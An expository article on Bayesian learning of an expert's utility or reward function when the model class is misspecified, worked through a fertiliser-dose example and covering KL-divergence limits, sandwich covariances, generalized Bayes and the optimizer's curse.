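# Uncertainty over an Expert's Utility Function When the Model Cannot Represent It

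## Learning an expert's utility function with a fixed formula

A utility function gives each option a number, higher for options that a person values more. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, medical researchers to compare treatments, and computer scientists to set the goals of automated systems. Few people could write down their own utility function, so researchers estimate it from evaluations, choices or demonstrations. The expert is the person or system that supplies these.

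To estimate an expert's utility function, a designer usually chooses a formula with a few unknown numbers, and an algorithm then looks for the numbers that fit the expert's behaviour. If some setting of these numbers matches how the expert evaluates options, more data will usually make the estimate more accurate. Often no setting matches, because the expert cares about something the formula omits or weighs things in a way it cannot express, but the algorithm still returns an answer. A Bayesian algorithm computes a probability for every setting instead of picking one, and these probabilities can indicate high confidence even when every setting is wrong.

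### Utility functions, features and model classes

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) says that a function u represents a person's preferences if the person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). Many functions represent the same preferences, since doubling every value or adding ten to it leaves the order unchanged. The sizes of the differences between values start to matter when the person must choose between a sure thing and a gamble, or when the data are ratings rather than rankings.

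The most faithful utility function would list one number per outcome, but such lists grow quickly. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) studied decisions about prenatal testing, where five attributes describe an outcome: the test used, the health of the fetus, whether the pregnancy is lost, what the parents learn, and whether a later pregnancy succeeds. These combine into 108 outcomes, which simplification reduces to 66, and interviewers in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour.

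A formula shortens the list. It computes utility from features, which are measured properties of an option, and in its commonest form it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

U(x; θ) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₖφₖ(x)

Here φ₁(x) is the value of the first feature for option x, and θ stands for all the unknown weights. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, still use this form for the objectives of autonomous agents. Other formulas are possible. Singpurwalla (2009), in *The Utility of Reliability and Survival*, asks how much reliability is worth to the people who demand it. This inquiry began with a question about whether a Marine Corps landing vehicle had a reliability above 0.999, which its design could not reach. One formula in that paper raises reliability to a power, and the exponent is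 the only unknown.

The model class is the set of utility functions that one formula can produce as θ takes all its possible values. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls a model misspecified if no parameter in the class reproduces the true reward function. "Reward" is the usual name for utility in problems that involve a sequence of decisions. A missing feature is a common cause of misspecification. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot whose owner pushes its arm because they want it to keep cups closer to the table. The robot's formula has no term for distance to the table, so its software can only treat the push as evidence about something else.

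### An example with fertiliser doses

Suppose an agronomist rates doses d of a fertiliser, and the agronomist's true utility is 2d − d². This utility rises from 0 at d = 0 to a peak of 1 at d = 1, then falls to 0 at d = 2 and −3 at d = 3. Each rating equals the true utility plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A planner who never sees the true formula will use the utility function learned from the ratings to choose a dose from 0 to 3.

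Model class L has the formula θd, with the dose d as its only feature. Model class Q adds the squared dose as a second feature, giving the formula θ₁d + θ₂d². Class Q contains the expert's true utility function, at θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = −1. Class L does not, because it contains only straight lines through the origin and the true function rises and then falls. Both classes have a flat prior, which treats all parameter values as equally plausible before the first rating.

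A planner who uses class L has measured everything relevant, since dose is the only physical quantity in the problem, but the formula cannot represent a curved relationship between dose and utility. A missing feature can therefore be a transformation of something already in the data, which better instruments would not reveal.

### How ratings, choices and demonstrations become evidence

A utility formula alone does not predict anything observable, so to learn θ, the designer must add a choice model. Given a utility function, the choice model assigns a probability to each thing the expert might say or do.

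For ratings, the usual assumption is that the expert reports the utility plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The probability density of a rating yᵢ for option xᵢ is then

p(yᵢ | θ) = exp(−(yᵢ − U(xᵢ; θ))² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

The density drops quickly as the prediction moves away from the rating. A miss of one standard deviation cuts it to 61% of its maximum, a miss of two to 14%, and a miss of three to about 1%. With σ = 0.5, a value of θ that predicts a utility of 1 for a dose the agronomist rated 0 is off by two standard deviations. Chajewska and Koller assumed Gaussian noise in their interviews. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, fit ratings by squared error, which amounts to the same assumption, but when they simulate careless raters they cut the noise off at the ends of a scale from 1 to 10. The Gaussian model is an approximation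 even for an honest and careful expert, because it gives some probability to ratings beyond the ends of any real scale.

An expert who picks one option from a set supplies no number at all. Here most work assumes Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of option a is

P(a | θ) = exp(β U(a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β U(b; θ))

The sum runs over every option b in the set. The choice precision β sets how consistently the expert picks better options. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the expert always takes the best option. If the agronomist had to choose between dose 1, with a utility of 1, and dose 2, with a utility of 0, the formula would give dose 1 a probability of 73% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) divides by a parameter λ where other papers multiply by β, so a higher λ means less consistent choices.

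Two arguments support this formula beyond its convenience. The first uses a random utility model, in which the expert's valuation of each option fluctuates and the expert picks whichever is highest at that moment. Benavoli explains that fluctuations with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, lead to the Boltzmann form, while Gaussian fluctuations lead to a slightly different curve that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In the second, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann form as the distribution that assumes the least about someone whose choices are good enough on average without being optimal. Neither argument shows that real experts behave like this. Because β and the utilities enter the formula only as a product, choices alone cannot distinguish an expert with strong preferences from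 one who chooses with great care. Designers typically fix β in advance.

Jeon and colleagues also show how the formula can describe many kinds of behaviour once someone specifies the set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two things on offer. In a demonstration, they are all the courses of action the expert could have taken. When a person switches a robot off, the options are that the robot stands still after what it has already done, or that it does what it was about to do. A person who gives a demonstration or switches a robot off never sees a list of options, so the designer has to guess what was on it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward function.

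Demonstrations usually consist of many actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the Boltzmann formula to each action separately. They replace the utility of an option with Q*, the total reward that follows from an action if all later actions are optimal, with later rewards counting for less. They assume that the expert's way of choosing actions doesn't change over time, so the probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

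The most informative type of data depends on how much is available. In a small simulated task, Larian and colleagues found that with five queries of each type, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible weights the most, because each one rules out many alternatives at once. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed the range further than demonstrations could, because any two courses of action can be compared.

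### Bayes' rule and point estimates

The choice model runs from θ to data, and Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

P(θ | data) = P(data | θ) × P(θ) / P(data)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability of each parameter value before seeing the data. P(data | θ) is the likelihood, which for independent ratings or choices is the product of one term per rating or choice. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. P(θ | data) is the posterior, which assigns a probability to every member of the model class. With a flat prior, as in the fertiliser example, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood.

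Many systems then reduce the posterior to a point estimate, one value of θ that they use as if it were known. There are three common choices:

- The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of θ that makes the data most probable, whatever the prior.
- The maximum a posteriori estimate, or MAP, is the value at the peak of the posterior.
- The posterior mean is the average of θ over the whole posterior.

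When the ratings have Gaussian noise of known variance, the formula is a weighted sum and the prior is flat, the MAP estimate and the posterior mean both equal the ordinary least-squares fit. A Gaussian prior shifts them together towards the centre of the prior. In synthetic tests by Chajewska and Koller, this shift brought the MAP weights closer to the true weights than the least-squares weights were.

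When the data are demonstrations, the estimates can differ. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states, where a reward in any one of three states would explain the expert's behaviour. A posterior over such explanations can have several peaks. The MAP is the reward at the highest peak, but Ramachandran and Amir consider the mean more representative. They can rarely calculate the mean exactly, so they estimate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw samples from the posterior. Point estimates remain appealing largely because they take less computation. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of teaching slides from Stanford, describes maximum likelihood as fast and scalable and recommends Bayesian inference for quantifying uncertainty.

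### Where the idea of an uncertain utility function came from

Traditional decision theory puts probabilities on the state of the world and takes the utility function as given. Chajewska and Koller proposed treating a person's utilities as random variables as well. They based their prior on interviews with 51 women at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco, which they used to learn how utility functions vary across a population, so that a new patient would need to answer fewer questions. Statistical studies of utilities already existed, but they were few. Singpurwalla cites work from 1951 in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee recorded how often people accepted various gambles, yet in 2009 still described statistical methods for eliciting utilities as almost non-existent. Boutilier observes that, in economics, distributions over utility functions were already central to the theory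 of games with incomplete information.

Computer scientists reached the same idea by studying behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's actions, and its early algorithms returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argued that a typical set of observations contains too little information for that, and put a prior on reward functions instead. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, then joined the two traditions by restating the problem as preference elicitation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still combines a prior over rewards with the Boltzmann formula and Bayes' rule, much as Ramachandran and Amir did.

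### Three sources of error

A planner that relies on an estimate of θ can choose badly because there is too little data, the choice model is wrong, or the utility formula is wrong. More data is certain to reduce only the first of these problems.

Class Q contains the agronomist's true utility. After three ratings, many pairs of θ₁ and θ₂ remain plausible. After three hundred, the posterior will have narrowed around 2 and −1, provided that the doses varied. A thousand ratings of dose 1 alone would determine the sum θ₁ + θ₂ but not the individual values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a problem in its own right, since even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour is often compatible with several reward functions. Larian and colleagues show that unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave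 the same kind of ambiguity, and they respond by collecting feedback from several environments.

A wrong choice model is harder to correct. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that assumes approximately optimal choice will infer that this person values smoking, and each further cigarette will strengthen the inference. It will also correctly predict that the person keeps smoking, so accurate predictions don't show that it has learned what the person wants. The same problem can arise with ratings. Chajewska and Koller had women's answers from two interview methods, marking a scale and considering gambles. The methods were known to give such different utilities that they analysed the answers as two separate databases. If an agronomist were too polite to give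 a rating below zero, learning from the ratings with class Q would produce the wrong utility function, even though Q contains the right one. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely free of such errors.

The utility formula can be wrong even when the expert is perfectly candid and the choice model is exactly right. In Class L, for example, the posterior narrows around the straight line closest to the data as ratings accumulate, so the planner assigns increasing probability to a utility function that the agronomist does not hold. Statisticians call both this case and a wrong choice model misspecification, because in both no value of θ reproduces the process that generated the data. Bobu and colleagues point out that keeping the full posterior does not in itself protect against this. The posterior divides all its probability among the members of the class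 and leaves none for the possibility that they are all wrong.

The fault is not always visible in the data either. Bobu and colleagues concede that a person may want something outside the model class while their behaviour still fits some member of it fairly well, so that the mismatch looks like ordinary noise. If the agronomist had rated only doses between 0 and 0.5, the line 1.6d would never differ from the true utility by more than 0.05, a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. It would take a very large number of such ratings to show that the curve bends, yet the planner can apply a dose of 3, well outside the rated range.

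## What the posterior settles on when no parameter is right

When every member of the model class is wrong, the posterior usually narrows around the parameter value whose predictions are least bad on average. Since the 1960s, statisticians have worked out which value that is and how to interpret the posterior's width.

### Which parameter wins

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much worse a distribution predicts data than the distribution that really produced them. Write p₀(y) for the true probability of an observation y, and p(y | θ) for its probability under θ. The divergence is

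D(θ) = E₀[log p₀(y) − log p(y | θ)]

where E₀ is an average over data from the true process and the logarithms are natural. D(θ) is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that an expert picks the first of two options 80% of the time, while some θ predicts 50%. The divergence is then 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 per choice. Over 100 choices this adds up to 19, which means that a typical record is more than 200 million times as probable under the true process as under θ.

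The best-fitting parameter, θ*, is the value with the smallest divergence. To see why the posterior gathers there, take any two parameter values and compare their posterior probabilities:

log [P(θ₁ | data) / P(θ₂ | data)] = log [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] + Σᵢ log [p(yᵢ | θ₁) / p(yᵢ | θ₂)]

The prior contributes a fixed amount, but the sum gets a new term with each observation. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches D(θ₂) − D(θ₁), since the true probabilities p₀ cancel. After n observations, the odds in favour of θ₁ are multiplied by roughly exp(n[D(θ₂) − D(θ₁)]). If θ₁ has the smaller divergence, this factor grows exponentially with n, even if the difference is slight and both values fit badly.

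In the fertiliser example, the divergence for class L is the average squared gap between the line θd and the true utility 2d − d², divided by 2σ². With doses spread evenly from 0 to 1, θ* is 1.25. The divergence at θ = 1 is only 0.042 higher, but after 100 ratings the data typically favour 1.25 over 1 by about 65 to 1, and after 1,000 ratings by about 10¹⁸ to 1.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates in this way for a wide range of models, including some with infinitely many parameters. They also show that the posterior can still converge on the right function under a common kind of misspecification, in which the class contains that function and only the assumed Gaussian shape of the noise is wrong. An agronomist whose errors had some other shape but averaged zero at every dose would therefore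 not mislead a planner who used class Q, whereas the agronomist who is too polite to give negative ratings would, because those errors are all in the same direction.

Extreme data can have a large effect on θ*. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) explains that the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the fit has to accommodate observations that are nearly impossible under the model. Suppose the agronomist rates 100 doses between 0 and 1 and once types 10 instead of 1 for dose 1. That slip raises the estimated slope by about 0.27, or three posterior standard deviations.

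### When several parameters fit equally well

The argument above holds only if one value of θ is better than all the others. Robert Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, dropped that assumption and showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values that he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it can contain several when the model is wrong. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed distribution over them.

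For example, an expert may be indifferent between two options and pick each half the time, while the model class contains only two utility functions. One gives the expert a 75% chance of picking the first option, and the other gives 25%. Both have the same divergence from the truth. Each pick multiplies or divides the odds between them by three, depending on which option the expert takes. After 100 picks, a split of 55 to 45 would be unremarkable, yet it would put the odds at about 59,000 to 1, and the planner would be nearly certain that the expert had a clear preference. With enough further picks, the odds would come to favor the other utility function, and they would keep switching between the two indefinitely.

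Exact ties are rare when θ can vary continuously. In class L the divergence is a parabola in θ, which has a single lowest point as long as at least one rated dose is above zero. In a later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, without assuming that the model is right. He also found that exponential models, which include the Gaussian, behave well under mild assumptions. Convergence can also fail when a system uses its posterior to choose its data, as *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* shows.

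### The questions asked decide the answer

D(θ) is an average over the data, so it depends on which options the expert evaluated. For class L, the minimum is at

θ* = 2 − E[d³] / E[d²]

where the averages run over the rated doses. If these spread evenly from 0 to A, the formula reduces to 2 − 3A/4. The same agronomist, with the same utility function and the same candour, therefore leads the planner to very different conclusions depending on the range:

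| Rated doses | θ* | Posterior standard deviation after 100 ratings | Dose the planner chooses | True utility of that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.25 | 0.087 | 3 | −3 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.043 | 3 | −3 |
| 0 to 3 | −0.25 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

In all three cases the posterior is many standard deviations from zero, so the planner is practically certain of the sign of θ. Ratings from 0 to 1 give a 95% credible interval of about 1.08 to 1.42. Every value in that interval makes dose 3 look best, although it is actually the worst dose available. Ratings from 0 to 3 make every plausible θ negative, so the planner applies nothing. No range leads the planner to dose 1, the agronomist's favourite, because a sloping line is always highest at one end.

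Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, prove that the best-fitting coefficients in a linear regression depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relationship is nonlinear. Two sound studies can therefore use the same variables and the same formula and obtain different coefficients. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends this to other kinds of regression by defining a model as misspecified if its fitted parameters depend on the distribution of the inputs. A planner could check for misspecification by fitting θ separately to low and high doses and seeing whether the answers agree. This check is weakest when the planner has data on only a narrow range of doses, because, as Buja and colleagues point out, almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow range.

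The same thing happens with comparisons, where the designer chooses which pairs of options the expert compares. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. A language model cannot represent every reward function, and they prove that the method finds the representable one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data.

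Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second answer is the best. The model has one adjustable number, α, and near its starting point it can only represent rewards of α, −α and 0, in that order. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, the fitted α is positive because people prefer the first, but a positive α ranks the best answer last. If most comparisons were between the first and second answers instead, α would be negative and the best answer would rank first. They assume unlimited comparisons from people who follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, so the reversal does not come from too little data or a wrong model of how people choose.

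*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), a paper on learners that choose their own questions, defines the best function in a class as the one with the smallest error on test inputs, the inputs on which the function will be used. If the planner is equally likely to apply any dose from 0 to 3, that function is −0.25d. A posterior based on the agronomist's ratings of doses from 0 to 1 will instead converge on 1.25d, and more ratings in that range will not change this.

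### What the width of the posterior measures

With a correct model, a 95% credible interval from a large sample is also a 95% confidence interval. If many planners each collected their own data, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true parameter. This follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out which parts of the theorem still hold when the model is wrong.

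They assume that the observations are independent draws from one process, that the likelihood varies smoothly with θ, that θ* is unique, and that the prior gives some probability to the values around it. Under these and some more technical conditions, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution. Its centre is the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ and its covariance is

V⁻¹ / n

Here V is the matrix of second derivatives of D(θ) at θ*, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse as θ moves away from θ*. If many planners each collected n observations, however, their estimates θ̂ would scatter around θ* with a different covariance:

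V⁻¹ E[ℓ̇ℓ̇ᵀ] V⁻¹ / n

Here ℓ̇ is the vector of derivatives of log p(y | θ) with respect to θ, taken at θ* for a single observation. Statisticians call V⁻¹E[ℓ̇ℓ̇ᵀ]V⁻¹ the sandwich covariance because E[ℓ̇ℓ̇ᵀ] sits between two copies of V⁻¹. When the model is correct, E[ℓ̇ℓ̇ᵀ] equals V, so the sandwich covariance simplifies to V⁻¹. When the model is wrong, the two generally differ, so the credible interval has the right centre but may have the wrong width.

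Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that estimates the mean of Gaussian data and assumes a variance of 1. If the true variance is σ², the posterior still converges on the true mean, but its width reflects the assumed variance. A 95% credible interval then contains the mean only about 67% of the time if σ is 2, and more than 99.9% of the time if σ is 0.5. Coverage approaches 0 as σ grows and 1 as it shrinks. A designer who overestimates an expert's consistency assumes too little variance, as in the σ = 2 case, and will trust the estimate too much.

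In class L the designer models the noise correctly but uses the wrong curve, which also makes the posterior too narrow. Suppose each planner draws 100 doses at random from 0 to 3. The posterior standard deviation is 0.029, but the planners' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.072, about two and a half times as large, so a 95% credible interval contains θ* only about 57% of the time. Collecting more ratings does not help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

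The extra variation comes from which doses are sampled. A sample with many high doses gives a steeper downward line than one with many low doses. Buja and colleagues show that this would happen even if the ratings contained no noise, because different random samples from a curve have different best-fitting lines. In this example, the curvature accounts for about 84% of the variance of the estimates, and the agronomist's noise accounts for the rest. The curvature matters less over narrower dose ranges, and coverage is about 83% for doses from 0 to 2 and 94% for doses from 0 to 1.

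Two details of the set-up make the shortfall this large. First, the planner treats σ as known to be 0.5. If the planner also estimated σ from the ratings, the estimate would include the curvature as extra noise, the interval would more than double in width, and coverage would rise to about 92%. Second, the planners draw their doses at random. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (Gao and Ding, 2026) shows that the sandwich formula is right for random inputs but generally gives intervals that are too wide for inputs that the researcher fixes in advance. If every planner used the same fixed list of doses, only the noise would vary between them, and the ordinary credible interval would contain the best-fitting slope for that list 95% of the time.

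With real data, conventional standard errors can be too small or too large. Buja and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, relating homelessness to income, vacancy rates and other local characteristics. The sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the conventional ones across the variables. The share of industrial property looked like a strong predictor under the conventional standard error, with a coefficient 2.8 standard errors from zero, but the coefficient was only 1.5 standard errors from zero under the sandwich.

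### Uncertainty about θ* and uncertainty about the expert

A planner could replace the posterior's covariance with an estimate of the sandwich covariance, and the intervals would contain θ* about as often as they should. The decisions in the fertiliser example would stay the same. With ratings from 0 to 1, the corrected interval runs from about 1.07 to 1.43, and every value in it makes dose 3 the best choice.

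The statistician David Freedman made this objection in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009). If a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, and the sandwich adds little. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but the parameter is probably meaningless, except perhaps as a descriptive statistic. In class L, θ* is a descriptive statistic. It is the average utility per unit of fertiliser over the rated doses, with larger doses counting for more. This average is true of the agronomist, but it doesn't identify the dose the agronomist would choose. Gao and Ding agree that researchers should first check whether the parameter means anything. They are more optimistic about randomised experiments, where they show that some regression coefficients keep a causal meaning even if the formula is wrong.

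The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty is easiest to see by splitting the error in a predicted utility into two parts. For any option x and any θ from the posterior, with u(x) as the expert's true utility,

U(x; θ) − u(x) = [U(x; θ) − U(x; θ*)] + [U(x; θ*) − u(x)]

The error in the estimated utility, U(x; θ) − u(x), has two parts. The posterior describes how large the first part, U(x; θ) − U(x; θ*), might be, and this part shrinks as data accumulate. The second part, U(x; θ*) − u(x), is the error of the best member of the class. It does not shrink with more data of the same kind, and the posterior does not measure it. After 100 ratings of doses from 0 to 1, the 95% credible interval for the utility of dose 3 is about 3.2 to 4.3. After 10,000 ratings it is about 3.7 to 3.8. The true utility is −3, so the estimate is still off by about 6.75 even though the interval is about a tenth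 as wide.

White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, show the same effect in a plot. They generated noisy data from a sine wave and fitted a straight line to 15, 50 and then 250 points. The credible band around the line narrowed as the number of points grew, although no straight line can follow the wave. They instead use a different kind of posterior, which they judge by how well its predictions as a whole cover the data.

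Better coverage of θ* does not mean better decisions. When the agronomist rates doses from 0 to 1, the credible interval contains θ* about 94% of the time, very close to the nominal rate, yet the planner applies the most harmful dose available. When the ratings run from 0 to 3, coverage falls to 57%, but the planner applies nothing and does no damage. The interval misses θ* more often because the line fits worse over the wider range. But that range also includes the doses the agronomist dislikes, and including them matters more to the decision than measuring the uncertainty in the slope accurately.

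### The posterior as an answer to a narrower question

If nobody believes the model is correct, it is unclear what the posterior probabilities are probabilities of. Goldstein said in 1981 that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case". Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) quote this in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* and reply that the posterior can be justified without assuming that any parameter is right.

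Their argument treats the choice of a posterior as a decision. Someone starts with a prior, sees the data, and has to choose a new distribution q over θ. Bissiri and colleagues score each candidate by

L(q) = E_q[−log p(data | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where E_q is the average over θ drawn from q, and a lower score is better. The average of −log p(data | θ) is small when q favours parameters that predicted the data well. KL(q ‖ prior), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior, is a penalty for moving far from the starting point. A line of algebra turns the score into

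L(q) = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log P(data)

Because log P(data) does not depend on q and a divergence is never negative, the score is lowest when q equals the posterior given by Bayes' rule. The derivation does not require the true process to belong to the model class.

Bissiri and colleagues require that updating on half the data and then on the other half give the same distribution as updating on all the data at once. They prove that, given their other assumptions, only the Kullback–Leibler penalty meets this requirement. They interpret the prior as expressing beliefs about θ*, the member of the class closest to the truth, and the posterior as updating those beliefs. If the model is correct, θ* is the true parameter and the usual interpretation applies.

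Jewson's review adopts this as the clearest account of what a Bayesian analysis means when the model is wrong. The posterior remains valid provided that one accepts the score as a good way to judge possible beliefs. Accepting the score does not make the posterior's width reliable, however, and in class L, coverage is 57% even for the quantity the posterior is supposed to be about. Jewson therefore describes methods that either change the weight of the data relative to the prior (tempering) or adjust the posterior to match the sandwich covariance.

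The reading also makes the prior harder to state. Since θ* depends on which doses the agronomist will rate, a planner needs to know those doses to have a sensible prior about it. Someone who knew roughly the shape of the agronomist's curve would expect a positive θ* if the rated doses were between 0 and 1, and a negative one if they were between 0 and 3. An ordinary prior about the agronomist's preferences would not depend on which doses were rated.

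McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, question how far such a distribution can count as belief. They distinguish a belief posterior, which follows from a joint probability model of the parameters and data, from a decision posterior, a rule for choosing parameters at random that balances fit against closeness to a default. Both can be coherent, but only a belief posterior's probabilities can be interpreted as betting odds in the usual way. They prove that an update built from a score like the one above gives a belief posterior only if the measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood, up to scale and terms that don't involve the parameters.

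The class L posterior passes this formal test. Its probabilities are those of someone convinced that the agronomist's utility is a straight line through the origin. A planner who uses the line only for convenience does not believe this, and would be unwise to bet at those odds on what the agronomist thinks of dose 3. But the same posterior is adequate for predicting further ratings between 0 and 1, where the best line typically misses the true utility by about 0.11, less than a quarter of the noise in a single rating.

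## How single estimates of the utility function mislead

The simplest way for a planner to choose a dose is to take a point estimate of θ and apply the dose that looks best under it. This can go wrong in three ways. The estimate leaves out other parameter values that fit the data equally well. The dose that looks best tends to be one whose value the estimate exaggerates. And if the formula lacks a feature, the estimate assigns that feature's effect to the wrong cause. In one common case, though, using a single estimate loses nothing.

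### When one estimate is enough

Suppose the planner wants the option with the highest expected utility, averaged over the posterior, and the formula is a weighted sum of features. For any option x,

E[U(x; θ)] = E[θ₁]φ₁(x) + E[θ₂]φ₂(x) + … + E[θₖ]φₖ(x) = U(x; E[θ])

because the planner knows the features and is uncertain only about the weights. The expected utility of every option equals its utility at the posterior mean, so the option that is best at the posterior mean is also best on average. The width of the posterior and the number of its peaks make no difference. The formula has to be linear in θ but not in the physical quantities, so class Q qualifies even though its curves bend.

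For example, a planner who uses class Q might give 55% probability to 2d − d², which peaks at dose 1, and 45% to 2d − 0.5d², which peaks at dose 2. The MAP estimate leads to dose 1, with an expected utility of about 1.23. The posterior mean is 2d − 0.775d², which leads to a dose of 1.29 and an expected utility of 1.29. Neither candidate function peaks at that dose, but it maximizes expected utility.

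The result extends to sequences of decisions. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the total value of a policy is linear in the rewards. Therefore, in a known environment, the policy that is best for the average reward function has the smallest expected shortfall from the best achievable value.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports the objection that the posterior mean averages over many reward functions that are inconsistent with the expert's demonstrations, so the resulting policy may contradict what the expert did. This matters if the goal is to imitate the expert, but less if the goal is to maximise expected utility, because an expert who sometimes makes mistakes should not be copied exactly.

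Using the mean of θ instead of averaging the utilities fails if the formula isn't linear in θ. Singpurwalla's formula raises reliability to an unknown power. Suppose that power is equally likely to be 1 or 9, and a buyer is considering an upgrade from 0.90 to 0.99 reliability. The expected gain in utility is 0.31, but at the mean power of 5 the gain is 0.36. If the upgrade costs 0.33 on the same scale, a buyer who relies on the mean power will buy it even though it costs more than the expected gain. The candidate utility functions also need a common scale, since multiplying one by ten would make it count ten times as much in the average.

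The derivation also assumes that the posterior probabilities are right. After 100 ratings of doses from 0 to 1, the posterior mean in class L is about 1.25, and acting on it means choosing the worst available dose.

### Alternatives that fit equally well

Several reward functions often explain an expert's behaviour equally well, so *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that algorithms that return only one may mislead.

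For example, a planner who uses class Q and has a thousand ratings of dose 1 alone can learn only that θ₁ + θ₂ is close to 1. The true function 2d − d² fits these ratings, but so do d and d². A standard least-squares routine often breaks such ties by returning the smallest weights that fit, here both 0.5. Under that estimate dose 3 has a utility of 6, so the planner applies it, although its true utility is −3.

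A Bayesian planner with a standard normal prior on each weight gets the same posterior mean and makes the same choice. But under the full posterior, the utility of dose 3 has a standard deviation of about 4.2 and an 8% chance of being below zero. A planner who knew this might ask for one rating of dose 3 first, or use a decision rule that takes the spread into account.

Real data sets are rarely this lopsided, but features that tend to occur together have a similar effect. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) analyses people who compare two answers from a language model and care about two features, such as truthfulness and how well the answer follows instructions. If one answer is better on both, the comparison reveals nothing about which feature matters more. Only comparisons in which the features disagree are informative, and when the features are normally distributed with correlation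 ρ, their share is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

One option is higher on one feature and lower on the other in half of all comparisons when the two features are uncorrelated, but in only 14% when their correlation is 0.9. At the higher correlation, the estimated weights depend on a small part of the data and are sensitive to outliers. They may still predict most new comparisons well, as long as the features remain correlated.

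### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased estimate becomes biased once someone uses it to choose. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest is more likely than the others to be too high, so the chosen option tends to be worth less than estimated.

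In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, since that is why the decision-maker chose it, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option. That difference averages zero for the truly best option, so it must average zero or more for the chosen one.

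If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options it is 1.54, and with thirty it is about 2. Disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They originally gave an average of 0.22 for a simulation with three options spaced one standard deviation apart, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised it to 0.54. The decision-maker in that simulation picks the best option 73% of the time. Positively correlated errors reduce the problem, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't favour any option.

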